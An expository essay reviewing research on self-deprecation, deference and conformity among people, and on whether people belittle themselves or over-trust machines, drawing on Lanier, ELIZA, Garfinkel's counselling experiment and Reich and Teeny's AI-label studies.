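# Self-deprecation and deference towards people and machines

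## Why people play themselves down or give way in company

Self-deprecation and deference are two ordinary ways of placing oneself below another person. A host deprecates herself when she calls her cooking "nothing special", and a junior engineer defers by dropping a sound objection because the senior engineer disagrees. Psychologists, sociologists and linguists have studied such behaviour since the 1950s, mostly as part of research on how people manage what others think of them. Some have since replaced the other person with a computer in their studies.

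A tempting argument connects the findings on people with those on machines. It has three steps:

1. People lower themselves before others, partly to control what those others think of them.
2. They do the same before machines that seem to be persons.
3. This leads them to over-trust machines, that is, to accept a machine's output more often than its reliability warrants.

Even if the rest is true, it does not follow that people over-trust machines. A person can speak meekly to a program that is right 99 times in a hundred and follow its answers without over-trusting it, or bark orders at a program and still accept every mistake it makes. We therefore need to distinguish what people say to the other party, what they privately believe, and whose answer they act on. Researchers who study how people behave in human company already make this distinction, but much of the older evidence concerns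 only one of the three.

### The terms

The larger subject is impression management, which Leary and Kowalski (1990), in *Impression Management*, define as the process by which people try to control the impressions others form of them. Self-presentation is nearly a synonym. Leary and Kowalski trace scientific interest in the subject to the sociologist Erving Goffman, whose book *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959) described people in company as performers who keep up a front before an audience and drop it backstage.

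Leary and Kowalski divide impression management into two steps. First, a person has to care how he comes across. He cares more when others can see what he does, when he depends on them for something he wants, and when he suspects that they don't see him as he would like. Then he has to settle on an image. His view of himself limits his options, because he may not be able to make a claim convincingly if he doesn't believe it, and because most people have some qualms about lying. Both steps can happen unconsciously. Employees tuck in their shirts on the way into the boss's office without thinking about it, and Leary and Kowalski add that habits formed in public can carry over into private settings.

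The image people present need not be false. It usually matches their private view of themselves or flatters it slightly, according to the research summarised by Lewis and Neighbors (2005). Self-deprecation is therefore somewhat puzzling, because it means presenting oneself as less able or less worthy than one could, whether or not one believes it. Kim and Parcell (2022), in *Construct-Validating Humility*, use the word more narrowly for a deliberate discounting of merits, usually by someone who knows he has the advantage and wants to seem approachable. The wider sense is safer, because a listener can rarely tell whether the speaker means it.

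Deference means putting another's judgement or wishes ahead of one's own. People can defer in speech, belief or action, and can easily do one without the others. For example, they defer in speech to hosts whose opinions they think absurd.

Low self-esteem differs from self-deprecation in that a person with low self-esteem thinks little of himself whether or not anyone is listening. In *The Construction and Maintenance of Social Self-Presentation in Ingratiation Encounters*, Tulips (1977) had 84 people describe themselves in a neutral setting and again to an interviewer they had reason to please. In the interview, 55 described themselves more favourably than before and 29 less favourably. Their level of self-esteem made no difference to whether their descriptions became more or less favourable.

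Self-deprecation is also close to humility, which Kim and Parcell define as an accurate assessment of oneself, an open mind, and the belief that other people have talents of equal worth. A surgeon who says that she operates well can therefore still be humble, while one who says that she just got lucky is being self-deprecating. When 553 people judged a self-introduction by a fictitious doctor, humility made the speaker seem more sincere and credible than self-deprecation did, and made readers more willing to deal with the speaker.

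### What people hope to gain

In 1982, the psychologists Edward Jones and Thane Pittman listed five tactics of impression management, and researchers still use their list. In each tactic, a person presents a certain image to get a certain response from others.

| Tactic | Image the person tries to create | Hoped-for return |
|---|---|---|
| Self-promotion | Capable | Respect |
| Ingratiation | Likeable | Affection |
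| Exemplification | Morally worthy | Moral respect |
| Intimidation | Dangerous | Compliance |
| Supplication | Needy, helpless | Help |

Self-deprecation can be a means of ingratiation or supplication. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, ingratiation aims to win affection and supplication aims to get help. Someone who says "I only got the prize because nobody else applied" hopes the listener will like her, while someone who says "I'm hopeless with forms" may be hoping the listener will fill one in.

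Jones began the research on ingratiation, and his 1964 definition is slightly disapproving. *Observers' Perceptions of Ingratiation Strategies and Context* (Hamilton, 1983) quotes it as "a class of strategic behaviors illicitly designed to influence" how attractive another person finds one's qualities. Ingratiation is illicit because it goes beyond the ordinary effort to be pleasant that everybody expects. Jones counted flattery, agreement with the other's opinions, and favourable or modest self-description among its methods, and JoVE, a publisher of teaching videos, lists self-deprecation as a form of such self-description. Agreeing with a superior's opinion to please him is also deference, though only in speech.

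People turn to ingratiation when good work alone will not get them what they want. In an experiment that Hamilton describes, Jones and colleagues found that subordinates ingratiated themselves more when they were bad at the task, or when they could not tell what standards the supervisor would apply. Flatterers have to hide their motive, because they end up worse off than before if the target sees through them. Jones thought that people often hide it from themselves as well, and Tulips agreed. Asking people whether they were being strategic therefore will not settle whether they were.

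Supplication also has a drawback, since people who get help this way lose respect. Leary and Kowalski note that people who "play dumb" to avoid threatening someone more powerful can lower their own self-esteem. Tulips doubted that wholesale self-deprecation could work at all, because someone who keeps running himself down drives people away, may seem ill rather than deserving, and is unlikely to do well when others are assessing his competence. On this view, we should expect people to be selective about what they belittle about themselves.

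### Face, and the weight of a criticism

People also play themselves down just to get through a conversation without giving offence. Much self-deprecation consists of a few words added to a request or a correction for this purpose. Goffman called what is at stake "face", the public self-image that people try to protect. He thought conversation rested on an unspoken contract in which each person defends their own face and helps to protect the other's.

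The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson turned this into a theory of politeness, which they set out in full in *Politeness* (1987). They divided face into a wish for approval and a wish to be left unhindered. A criticism offends against the wish for approval, a request against the wish to be left alone. How much politeness the speaker needs depends on the weight of the act, for which they gave a formula:

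*W* = *D* + *P* + *R*

The weight of an imposition depends on the social distance between speaker and hearer (*D*), the hearer's power over the speaker (*P*), and the size of the imposition as their culture ranks it (*R*). As the weight rises, speakers move from bluntness to friendly softening, then to apology, hedging and deference, then to hints, and finally to saying nothing.

Suppose Maya finds a wrong total in a report, and each term is scored from 1 to 5. Pointing out the error is a moderate imposition, so *R* is 3 throughout. If a close colleague wrote the report, *D* and *P* are both 1, and the weight is 5. Maya says, "The total on page four is wrong." If the author is the head of the department, whom Maya has met twice, *D* is 4, *P* is 5, and the weight is 12. Now she says, "I'm probably misreading this, and I'm no good with spreadsheets, but could the total on page four be off?"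 If the head had found the same error in Maya's report, *D* would still be 4, but *P* would be only 1 because Maya has little power over the head. The weight would be 8, and the head could be fairly direct.

The numbers are only illustrative, since Brown and Levinson supplied no units. Adding the terms is also a simplification, because a difference in rank may hardly count between old friends. The formula leaves open whether Maya believes what she says about herself. Everything she said before "but" was self-deprecation, but she may be excellent with spreadsheets and need not have believed any of it. She also got the correction across. Her deference leaves a wrong number in the report only when the weight becomes so great that she keeps quiet.

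### Cadets and their seniors

The armed forces are a good place to study power because everybody knows everybody else's rank. Jones, Gergen and Jones (1963) ran an experiment with students in a naval unit of the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, the American programme that trains officers at universities. Members of lower and higher rank described themselves to one another. The experimenters placed more importance on mutual liking with some participants than with a control group, to give them a stronger reason to ingratiate themselves. The low-ranking participants expected to deal with their senior again and knew that the senior was aware of their reason to please.

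Tulips reports that under these conditions, the low-ranking participants presented themselves less favourably than the control group did, but only on the traits they had marked as particularly important.

That selectivity makes sense if the aim was to avoid challenging a superior. Tulips suggests that juniors in a naval hierarchy would tend to look up to their seniors for the important traits, such as leadership and knowledge of naval skills, so a junior who claimed those traits would be competing with the seniors. This is a reasonable guess, but the experimenters did not measure admiration directly.

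People of higher rank also want to make a good impression. Leary and Kowalski read the study as showing that both ranks try to do so within the limits of their position. Superiors have another reason to be modest, which the sociologist Peter Blau described in 1960. Their evident qualities put people off, and admitting a shortcoming makes them more approachable. A senior officer who jokes about his bad handwriting, for example, is probably not doing so out of fear.

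A later naval experiment helps to show that low rank alone does not produce self-deprecation. Gergen and Taylor (1969), in *Social Expectancy And Self-Presentation In A Status Hierarchy*, told half of their participants that the task called for productivity and the other half that the aim was group solidarity. When the partner had voiced no expectations, low-status participants presented themselves more positively if the aim was productivity and became more self-demeaning if it was solidarity. High-status participants did not change. A settled low opinion of oneself would be unlikely to reverse because an experimenter described the task differently. The low-status participants seem to have been trying to appear useful as juniors, by showing competence when the aim was productivity and harmlessness when it was solidarity.

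### Friends and strangers

Most conversation takes place between people who are roughly equal in rank and already know each other. *When Modesty Prevails* (Tice and colleagues, 1995) reports five studies comparing how people present themselves to friends and to strangers. In the first two, people consistently presented themselves more modestly to friends than to strangers.

How people present themselves probably depends partly on what the listener already knows. A stranger may learn of a person's merits only if that person mentions them, but a friend already knows about the degree and the promotion, so boasting only makes a bad impression. Leary and Kowalski describe earlier experiments that fit this. People whose achievements were public knowledge were under pressure to downplay them, and those who did so slightly were better liked. In another experiment, Barry Schlenker gave participants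 invented scores on a test of social sensitivity. Those who thought others had seen their score described themselves in line with it, while those who thought it was secret described themselves favourably however low it was.

Tice and colleagues also had participants reverse the usual pattern, by being modest with strangers or talking themselves up with friends. These participants afterwards remembered less of the conversation. The researchers interpret both behaviours as going against established habits, which presumably takes attention that would otherwise have gone to what the other person was saying. If so, ordinary modesty among friends is so thoroughly learned that departing from it takes effort, rather than a choice people calculate afresh each time.

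People can act out of habit even when the habit doesn't suit the audience, which would favour the idea that they carry their manners over to anything that converses. But a new conversation partner is a stranger, and people present themselves more flatteringly to strangers. The general fact that people manage impressions is therefore not enough to predict that they will belittle themselves before an unfamiliar machine. A difference in power might lead them to do so, or a feeling of inferiority on the trait in question.

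### Lines on a card

The best-known experiments on giving way in a judgement are those of the psychologist Solomon Asch in the 1950s. Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched a given line in length. The task was easy, and people working alone made far fewer than one error on average. But each session had only one real participant. The others were accomplices, though he believed they were participants too. He had to announce his answer just after they had announced theirs, and on 12 of the 18 judgements they all named the same plainly wrong line. Macmillan's textbook chapter *How Others Influence Our Behavior* reports that participants went along with the majority 37% of the time, and that about three-quarters did so at least once.

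People might give way to a group because they don't want to stand out, or because they think so many people can't all be wrong. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard gave these two reasons their standard names. They defined normative influence as "an influence to conform with the positive expectations of another", and informational influence as an influence to accept what another says "as evidence about reality". According to Macmillan's *Effects of Others' Examples and Opinions*, Asch thought that his participants had yielded more to normative influence. Deutsch and Gerard tested this by changing who could see the answers.

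The 101 participants were students at New York University. Each made two series of 18 judgements, one with the lines in view and one from memory, and the others gave a wrong answer on 24 of the 36. In the face-to-face version, three accomplices sat with the student, much as in Asch's procedure. In the anonymous version, the students sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button. Lights on a panel supposedly showed what the other three had chosen, but an accomplice of the experimenters controlled them. A further version kept the partitions and added a prize. The students learned that they belonged to one of twenty groups, and that each member of the five groups with the fewest errors would receive a pair of tickets to a Broadway play.

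Some students in the first two versions also wrote down their own answer before learning what the others had chosen. The table gives the average number of errors that were in the same direction as the group's.

| Setting | Wrote nothing first | Wrote answer on an unsigned sheet, later thrown away | Wrote answer on a signed sheet for the experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 | 1.67 | 2.52 |
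| Anonymous | 5.92 | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| Anonymous, with team prize | 12.47 | – | – |

Hiding the answers removed 1.16 errors, or about a sixth of the total. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that normative influence had caused some of the errors made face to face, and that the errors that remained behind the partitions came largely from treating the others' answers as evidence. But their questionnaires showed that many students did not realize that nobody could trace their answers back to them, so some may still have felt embarrassed. The 5.92 errors made behind the partitions are therefore best read as an upper limit on what information alone produced.

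The prize had a much larger effect. Although it rewarded accuracy, it more than doubled the errors. Seven of the fifteen students in that version said, without prompting, that they felt obliged to the rest of the group, and none in the comparison group did. Deutsch and Gerard argue that students in both versions already assumed the others were trying, so the prize did not make teammates' answers better evidence by giving students reason to expect more effort. That seems fair for a task this simple, and effort is in any case a poor explanation for a group that sees a short line as a long one.

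Writing an answer down first had the largest effect, cutting errors in the anonymous setting from 5.92 to 1.37. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students thought somebody might read the sheet, so they had another group write each answer on a child's erasable pad and then wipe it away. Errors averaged 3.90, well above the figures for paper but still below those for students who had written nothing. The lights on the panel were the same in every version. If students had followed them only because they believed their own eyes were mistaken, a note that nobody else would see should not have made so much difference. However, committing to an answer also makes people slower to give it up when they have good reason to.

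Students also gave way more when they were unsure. Across 99 students, errors averaged 2.20 with the lines in view and 2.60 from memory. Students who began with the memory series made more errors throughout. Having given way when unsure, they gave way more readily afterwards, even when they could see the lines.

Deutsch and Gerard also briefly considered the influence of a machine. Someone who has judged which of two lines is longer may well change his mind if a measuring instrument he has always found reliable gives a different result. They thought this could hardly count as normative influence "except in the most indirect sense". On their view, a machine can inform people but can scarcely shame them. Anyone who argues that people lower themselves before machines has to show that this no longer holds once a machine seems to be a person. The example also suggests a rival explanation for over-trust,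 which is that people might accept too many of a machine's errors simply because they overestimate its accuracy, without wishing to please it or lowering themselves.

### How good is the evidence for strategy?

The most direct way to test whether people lower themselves strategically is to keep the person the same and change the audience. Jetten, Hornsey and Adarves-Yorno did this for deference in *When Group Members Admit To Being Conformist*. They started from the premise that people generally deny being conformists. When 71 social psychologists in Australia and New Zealand rated conformity by e-mail on a nine-point scale, they gave themselves 3.93 and people in general 5.72. Junior researchers admitted to more conformity than senior ones, 4.53 against 3.73. But this difference appeared only among the 22 who shared the experimenters' specialty and so knew that colleagues in their field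 would read the answers. In a later study, the team told some participants that their answers would be public and others that they would be private. Only the juniors called themselves more conformist in public.

So some professed deference is for show. The juniors were showing their colleagues that they could fit in, and they claimed more independence when no colleagues were watching. Similarly, Petrova (2026), in *New research suggests women strategically use modesty to avoid backlash*, reports a study in which women expected other women to judge self-promotion harshly and used modesty to avoid that judgment.

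Elsewhere the strategic explanation is weaker than textbooks tend to suggest. The 29 people who became modest in Tulips's interviews had little tactical reason to do so, since they expected no further dealings with the interviewer, who did not know that they had a reason to please. Tulips looked for an explanation and found that the modest participants had rated their interviewer somewhat higher than the others had (15.75 against 11.63), but the difference was not significant on the usual two-sided test. They may have felt small beside someone impressive, in which case their modesty was sincere.

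Robinson and colleagues (1995), in *On the Advantages of Modesty*, found that people disliked self-deprecators, partly because they seemed not to know themselves well. Speakers who gave a balanced account of themselves did best. If self-deprecation often fails to win people over, its persistence needs another explanation, and habit is the obvious candidate. Slightly understating achievements that everybody already knows about does seem to help, but going as far as belittling them does not seem to.

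Much of the modesty that researchers report is also only relative. In an experiment by Lloyd Stires and Edward Jones that Tulips discusses, participants whose target knew they had a reason to please described themselves less favourably than those whose target did not know. But they still described themselves more favourably than they had in a neutral setting, so they were boasting less rather than deprecating themselves. The low-ranking participants in the naval experiment were also modest by comparison with a control group, which cannot establish that anyone ranked himself below his own private estimate.

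People also play themselves down out of convention. In much of East Asia, good manners have traditionally called for turning aside compliments and speaking slightingly of one's own work or gifts, where an American would say thank you. Someone who follows such a rule reveals very little about their strategy or beliefs, and a listener would learn more if they broke it. Norms about deference also vary between societies. Jetten and colleagues point out that individualistic societies teach people to admire independence, which gives them a reason to hide how much they go along with others. Leary and Kowalski cite the Indian psychologist Janak Pandey, who suggested that impression management may be more common where economic and political opportunities are scarce, because more then depends on the favour of those who hand them out. Researchers have found considerable conformity wherever they have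 repeated Asch's experiment, with some variation between cultures and some decline in North America since the 1950s. The cadets and the New York students were all in the United States, so the size of the effects in these experiments, and perhaps the choice of what to be modest about, may differ elsewhere.

### Saying "you know better" and believing it

According to OpenTextBC's *Influencing and Conforming*, informational influence normally leads to private acceptance, a real and lasting change of opinion. Normative influence doesn't require that change. Deutsch and Gerard observed that people can conform outwardly and "say things which one disbelieves", and that they can also take an opponent's word as evidence without wanting to agree with him.

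People say "you know better" for different reasons. Suppose a pharmacist thinks a consultant has prescribed too large a dose. She telephones, the consultant insists, and she says, "Well, you know better than I do." She may mean it and dispense the drug. She may not mean it, but dispense the drug anyway to avoid a quarrel. Or she may say it to end the call politely, then look up the dose and ring someone else. A transcript of the call would be the same in all three cases. If the dose is wrong, the patient is in equal danger in the first two cases, but the remedies are different. If she believed the consultant, she needs to learn how often consultants make this mistake. If she was avoiding a quarrel, she already knows enough and needs an easier way to object. If she rang someone else, she needs no remedy, because she deferred only in speech.

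## Whether people belittle themselves beside a machine

In the mid-1990s, technology companies were promoting "intelligent agents", programs that would learn users' tastes and then choose news, music or films for them. Jaron Lanier, the computer scientist who coined the term "virtual reality", called the idea "both wrong and evil" in *Agents of Alienation*. He expected the programs to work badly, but he objected mainly because he thought people would make themselves dumber to make the programs look smart. According to Warren Sack's *Artificial Human Nature*, the essay appeared in July 1995 in *Interactions*, a journal for digital designers. Lanier had already circulated versions of it on the web and in lectures.

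Lanier's users belittle themselves in an unusual way, through what they believe and do, and mostly without noticing. They want no favour from the program and need not say anything modest to it. When Maya told the head of department that she was no good with spreadsheets, by contrast, she wanted to correct an error without giving offence.

### From deference to self-limitation

Lanier describes the process in five steps:

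1. A person gives a program extra deference because it is supposed to be "smart" and "autonomous".
2. She starts to think of the computer as being like a person.
3. She starts to think of herself as being like the computer.
4. She limits herself to the categories and procedures that the computer can represent, without realising what she has lost.
5. If the program is an agent that works from a model of her, she also limits her behaviour to what fits the model.

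Lanier compares projecting personality onto a computer to what a child does with a teddy bear. He attributes the change in how the user sees herself to "unavoidable psychological algebra", by which he seems to mean that if the computer is like me, I must be like the computer. His examples of lost categories come from the arts, where "music becomes MIDI". MIDI is a standard that represents music as separate notes, each with a pitch, a start and a stop, which suits a keyboard better than a voice. He thinks agents compromise the people who use them, whereas ordinary software of this sort compromises only what people make.

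Lanier's main evidence is the Newton, a handheld computer that Apple sold in the 1990s. In *Wetware meets software*, a panel discussion with Bilgrami and Sackeim, he explained that its calendar could detect whom the owner phoned regularly, or where she usually had lunch with a friend, and would then remind her to do so again. He said owners began to narrow their habits to match, contorted themselves to take simple notes, and favoured tasks that fitted into a database, such as "Call Mom!"

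Lanier thought that this would also hold back software, because designers learn from users' complaints. People will complain when a program they regard as a tool fails, but if they regard it as intelligent, they are more likely to assume that they are the ones who should change. In *My Problem with Agents*, he says that novices already defer to computers in this way and blame themselves when a computer is hard to use.

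Jaron Lanier returned to the argument in his book *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), with new examples from social networks. The blog Subrealism (2010) summarises his complaint that Facebook sorted people by relationship status, gender, age and location, and let them present themselves only in ways the interface allowed.

### How well the steps hold up

Giving a program extra deference is a mistake only if the program doesn't deserve it. Lanier had reason to think that the agents of 1995 didn't, but that isn't enough to support the argument that calling a program smart makes people defer to it regardless of its quality. In *Mindless Thought Experiments*, Lanier also predicts when this will happen. People quickly reject a program that makes silly decisions about household finance, because they understand the subject. They tolerate one that teaches children, because they know little about how children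 learn. So we should expect machines to impress people most easily where quality is hardest to judge. As we will see, people who read jokes and poems labelled as the work of AI were not impressed in this way.

The "psychological algebra" is the weakest part of the argument. People don't draw every conclusion that logic permits, even if likeness may logically run both ways. A child who treats her teddy bear as a person does not conclude that she is a stuffed toy. There is also some evidence that contact with a person-like program can have the opposite effect. Sack quotes the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who found that using ELIZA, an early conversation program, strengthened people's sense that they have a soul or spirit and are "not like computers at all". Turkle called this the "romantic reaction", and Sack attributes the same reaction to Lanier.

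Lanier is more convincing when he says that people narrow what they do to suit software. But they can do that for several reasons that have nothing to do with a low opinion of themselves:

- **They may have no choice.** A man who picks "single" from a menu on Facebook may privately think that his situation is much more complicated.
- **They may want something.** Lanier points out that many people arrange their finances to please the databases that calculate credit ratings. They can do this while thinking the formula idiotic, because they want the loan. This is ordinary impression management, with the lender as the audience and the machine as a go-between.
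- **The program may hide the alternatives.** If an agent shows a reader only the kind of article she has read before, she will read a narrower range of articles however highly she thinks of her own judgement.

Pattie Maes, Lanier's chief opponent on agents, drew attention to the last of these. In *Intelligence Augmentation* (1998), she described two versions of a personalised newspaper that her group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had built. One selected articles for the reader, which risked giving the reader "tunnel vision". The other left the newspaper whole and highlighted the articles the reader would probably like. Maes argued that a better interface could prevent the narrowing. If she was right, the narrowing was at least partly caused by what the agent concealed, and a user could go on thinking of it as an agent without harm.

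Maes conceded that people lose some abilities through automation. She called the pocket calculator an "amputation" because people who rely on it lose the tricks of mental arithmetic that earlier generations knew. She didn't mind losing the ability to check whether there was milk in the fridge, but thought people should be careful about which other abilities they gave up. Acknowledging such a loss isn't self-deprecation, since someone who says she can no longer do long division in her head may be right.

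Maes also disputed Lanier's claim that an agent differs from an ordinary filter only in the mind of the user. Unlike a conventional tool, an agent runs continuously and acts without waiting for instructions. People therefore have a reason to think of it differently, just as they distinguish a travel agent from a timetable. Delegation also does not require a person-like character, and Maes said that most of her laboratory's agents had none.

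Sack also makes a more philosophical objection of his own, which is that saying software makes people into "lesser beings" requires some idea of what a full human being is. Sack thinks Lanier treats human nature as obvious and essentially unchanged by technology, although people differ partly because they have grown up with different tools. A composer who has always worked with MIDI may not feel that anything is missing. Lanier can partly answer this, since he says he does not want to set any limit on what a person might be. But he still has to explain why adapting to a computer diminishes a person when adapting to a piano does not.

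Lanier's observations of Newton owners cannot settle these questions. He doesn't say how many owners he watched or compare them with people who used a paper diary, who presumably also wrote down tasks in whatever form fitted the page. We also don't know what the owners thought of themselves. Lanier says designers could package the same capabilities as an intelligent agent or as a plain tool, and that users would adapt themselves more if told the program was autonomous. A better test would therefore be to give two groups the same program under different descriptions, then compare how much they changed their habits, how often they complained, and how they rated their own ability.

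### Smarter machines or softer judges

Lanier applies the same suspicion to the most famous test of machine intelligence. In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a judge exchange typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and try to tell which was which. Lanier argues that when a machine fools the judge, the judge may have become more like a machine, though people usually conclude that the machine has become more like a human being. The test measures only whether the judge can tell the person and the machine apart, so a worse judge and a better machine produce the same result. In *You Are Not a Gadget*, he suggests that people may have lowered their standard of intelligence until the machine seems to meet it.

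Lanier is right that a pass is ambiguous. But researchers can distinguish computers getting smarter from people getting stupider, which he doubts any experiment can do, if they keep the old machine. Suppose that judges correctly identify program A 90% of the time, and that ten years later new judges identify program B only 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The fall might be due to the program or to the judges, so researchers have the new judges test program A as well. If they still catch it 90% of the time, they are as hard to fool as the old judges, and B is better than A. If they catch it only 60% of the time, B has no advantage over A, and the judges have become easier to fool. The comparison isn't perfect, since people may have learned A's tricks in the meantime, but that would make the new judges look sharper rather than duller.

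Another way to answer Lanier is to use tests with no human judge, such as chess, where the rules decide who has won. The panel discussed Deep Blue, the chess computer that Garry Kasparov had recently beaten. Bilgrami and colleagues recount that Kasparov found after the first few games that he had to play differently against it than against a human. He adapted to the machine to defeat it rather than to make it look clever.

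Mathematical proof is a stronger example because proof-checking programs such as Lean accept a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45% came with code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Mathematicians still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, but the checker would reject a false step however generous they were, so lowered standards cannot explain these results.

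In *Mindless Thought Experiments*, Lanier wrote that when software seemed smart, it was "more likely than not" that a person was changing to make it seem so. He reasoned that people were more mentally agile than any software then in existence. This was a reasonable assumption about the Newton, but it no longer works as a general rule. He told the panel that machines already outdid people at particular tasks. His suspicion is still partly justified where the only test is whether a user is satisfied, as with a consoling conversation or a birthday poem, since users can become less demanding even as a machine improves.

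### Making sense of a poor partner

Good evidence shows that people will work hard to make a conversation partner seem sensible. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel described one demonstration in *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967). He told ten undergraduates that a department of psychiatry was exploring new ways of giving advice about personal problems. Each student explained a problem to a supposed counsellor in the next room, then asked at least ten questions that the counsellor could answer only with yes or no. After each answer, the student disconnected the intercom and recorded what he made of it.

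Garfinkel had fixed the series of yeses and noes in advance with a table of random numbers, so the answers had nothing to do with the questions. The students still heard them as advice and generally saw at once what the counsellor "had in mind". When an answer was puzzling, they waited for later ones to make it clear. When two answers contradicted each other, they supposed that the counsellor had since learned more or changed his mind, or perhaps didn't know enough about the problem. Sometimes they decided they had phrased the question badly.

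Blaming one's own phrasing is close to what Lanier describes. But the students also had other explanations, one of which blamed the counsellor. They mostly overrated the advice without underrating themselves. They also believed they were talking to a human, so it does not take a machine, or the word "smart", to make people this charitable.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, showed that people would be just as charitable towards a program. He published ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to talk by reflecting their own words back to them. The program looked for keywords in what the user typed and rearranged the sentence according to a rule. If someone typed that she was tired of work, it might ask how long she had been tired of work.

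Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a therapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing without appearing stupid. If a patient says that he went for a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies, "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users made the same assumption about its replies. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, tried it and asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges. He was appalled when Kenneth Colby, a psychotherapist who had collaborated with him, proposed using such programs for treatment.

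*What's an Agent, Anyway?* reproduces logs from July 1992 in which a user under the name Barry spends 13 days trying to seduce Julia, a chat program. Barry suspected twice that Julia was a robot, but it isn't clear that he ever figured it out. Julia's responses stayed the same from day to day, so any progress Barry thought he was making was imagined.

These cases support part of Lanier's argument. Users can supply much of the intelligence they find in a program, and a Turing test with a judge as willing as Barry would show very little about the program. But Barry shows no sign of thinking less of himself. A person can think more highly of a machine without thinking less of himself, so researchers have to ask him about himself to find out whether he does both.

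### A machine's opinion of its user

A machine might affect how people see themselves by expressing an opinion of them. When a person does this, psychologists call the effect reflected appraisal. Wallace and Tice (2012), in *Reflected Appraisal through a 21st-Century Looking Glass*, define it as the process by which people's views of themselves are influenced by what they think others think of them. The effect tends to be stronger when the other person matters to them. If people treat a computer as a person, its praise or criticism might affect them as a person's would, but if they treat it merely as an instrument, its praise should do little for their self-regard beyond any information it contains.

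*The Electronic Mirror* (De Laere, Lundgren and Howe, 1998) compared feedback from human-like and machine-like interfaces and looked for changes in how people appraised themselves. *Social reactions toward people vs. computers* (Aharoni and Fridlund, 2007) counts it among the studies in which adults applied the same social rules to computers as to people.

A computer's verdict could affect people exactly as a human verdict does without making them belittle themselves beside it, since favourable feedback would raise their opinion of themselves and unfavourable feedback would lower it. Wallace and Tice report that people absorb feedback into their self-image faster when it is flattering and fits what they already believe. People with low self-esteem are more affected by what they think others think of them, and have more trouble dismissing criticism. We might therefore expect praise from a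 machine to raise most people's opinion of themselves, and criticism from one to do most harm to people with low self-esteem.

People may also dismiss a machine that judges them. In an experiment with 40 students, Aharoni and Fridlund used the same recorded voice for every mock job interview, but told some students that it belonged to a computer. Students whom the "computer" turned down tended to rate it as less intelligent and less objective, though neither difference was statistically significant. If the tendency is real, it is the opposite of what Lanier describes in novices, who blame themselves when the computer fails.

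### Jokes, drawings and facts about rain

People also judge themselves by comparison with others, whether or not the others have any opinion of them. A runner feels slow beside a faster runner who hasn't noticed her. *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?* (Reich and Teeny, 2025) tested whether people compare themselves with AI in this way. Its seven main experiments are close to the test needed for Lanier's argument, because the groups being compared saw the same work and only its label differed.

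In the first experiment, 400 people recruited online read a joke about an antidepressant. Half learned that a generative AI had written it, and the other half that another survey participant had. They rated from 1 to 7 whether they thought they could have come up with a better joke. The other experiments asked similar questions about other kinds of work. The table gives the average ratings and the difference between them in standard deviations (*d*). A *d* of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

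| Work shown | Participants | Confidence when labelled AI | Confidence when labelled human | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 400 | 3.71 | 3.24 | 0.27 |
| Drawing | 399 | 4.07 | 3.00 | 0.56 |
| Poem | 400 | 3.74 | 2.91 | 0.49 |
| Story about rain | 400 | 5.00 | 3.90 | 0.67 |
| Cartoon caption | 401 | 3.77 | 3.05 | 0.45 |
| Weak or strong cartoon caption | 802 | 3.61 | 3.19 | 0.24 |
| Story about rain, second test | 802, with the row below | 5.36 | 4.37 | 0.62 |
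| Facts about rain | 802, with the row above | 3.05 | 3.03 | About 0 |

For every kind of creative work Reich and Teeny tested, people were more confident that they could do better when they thought an AI had produced it. This was true even of the poem, which was by Robert Frost. They explain this as people comparing themselves with something they consider less able. Participants rated the AI as less able than a human credited with the same work, and lower ratings were associated with higher confidence in themselves.

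The label also affected what people did. After reading the story, participants could write one of their own or finish the survey. Of those who thought a person had written the story, 14.5% chose to write, compared with 23.5% of those who thought an AI had. Participants were paid for their time, so they had little reason to take on extra work just for show.

They were more confident, but their captions weren't any funnier. In the first caption experiment, 401 participants each wrote a caption for a cartoon of a mouse pointing a revolver at a cat. Those who had just seen a caption labelled as AI rated their own as funnier than the other participants rated theirs, 3.52 against 3.16. Three raters who didn't know which label each writer had seen found no difference in how funny the two groups' captions were, with averages of 1.92 and 1.98.

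These results are a problem for Lanier's account. If he is right, people should be quick to believe that a machine is good at jokes, poems and drawings, because these are hard to judge objectively. Instead, the participants rated the machine's work lower and thought more highly of themselves beside it. However, spending a minute or two on a single joke is very different from spending months with a device that organises one's day. Lanier could also reply that someone may feel superior to a program and still arrange her life around its categories.

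Answers to the main question, "Could you have done better than this?", depend on what people think of the author as well as what they think of themselves. The main experiments also had no group that saw the work unlabelled, so we cannot tell whether the AI label raised people's confidence or the human label lowered it. People's ratings of their own captions are better evidence of a change in self-regard, and the difference in those ratings was smaller (*d* = 0.22).

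The paragraph of facts about rain gave a different result. Participants were not very confident that they could improve on it, but it made no difference whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. They rated the two supposed authors about equally able, at 5.19 for the person and 5.04 for the AI. So when participants rated the AI about as able as a person, the boost in confidence disappeared, but they didn't belittle themselves beside it either.

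Reich and Teeny's explanation implies that people would lose confidence beside a machine they thought was better than them. Two supplementary experiments, each with 800 people, support this. Participants were less confident in their own creative ability when Reich and Teeny described the AI as emotionally deep or authentic than when they described it as lacking those qualities. The same descriptions had the same effect when applied to a human author. Participants were still more confident overall beside an author labelled as AI than beside one labelled as human, but this gap evidently depends on people's low opinion of machine creativity, which can change. Reich and Teeny collected their data between June 2024 and February 2025, and people who have since seen better work from AI may rate themselves differently beside it.

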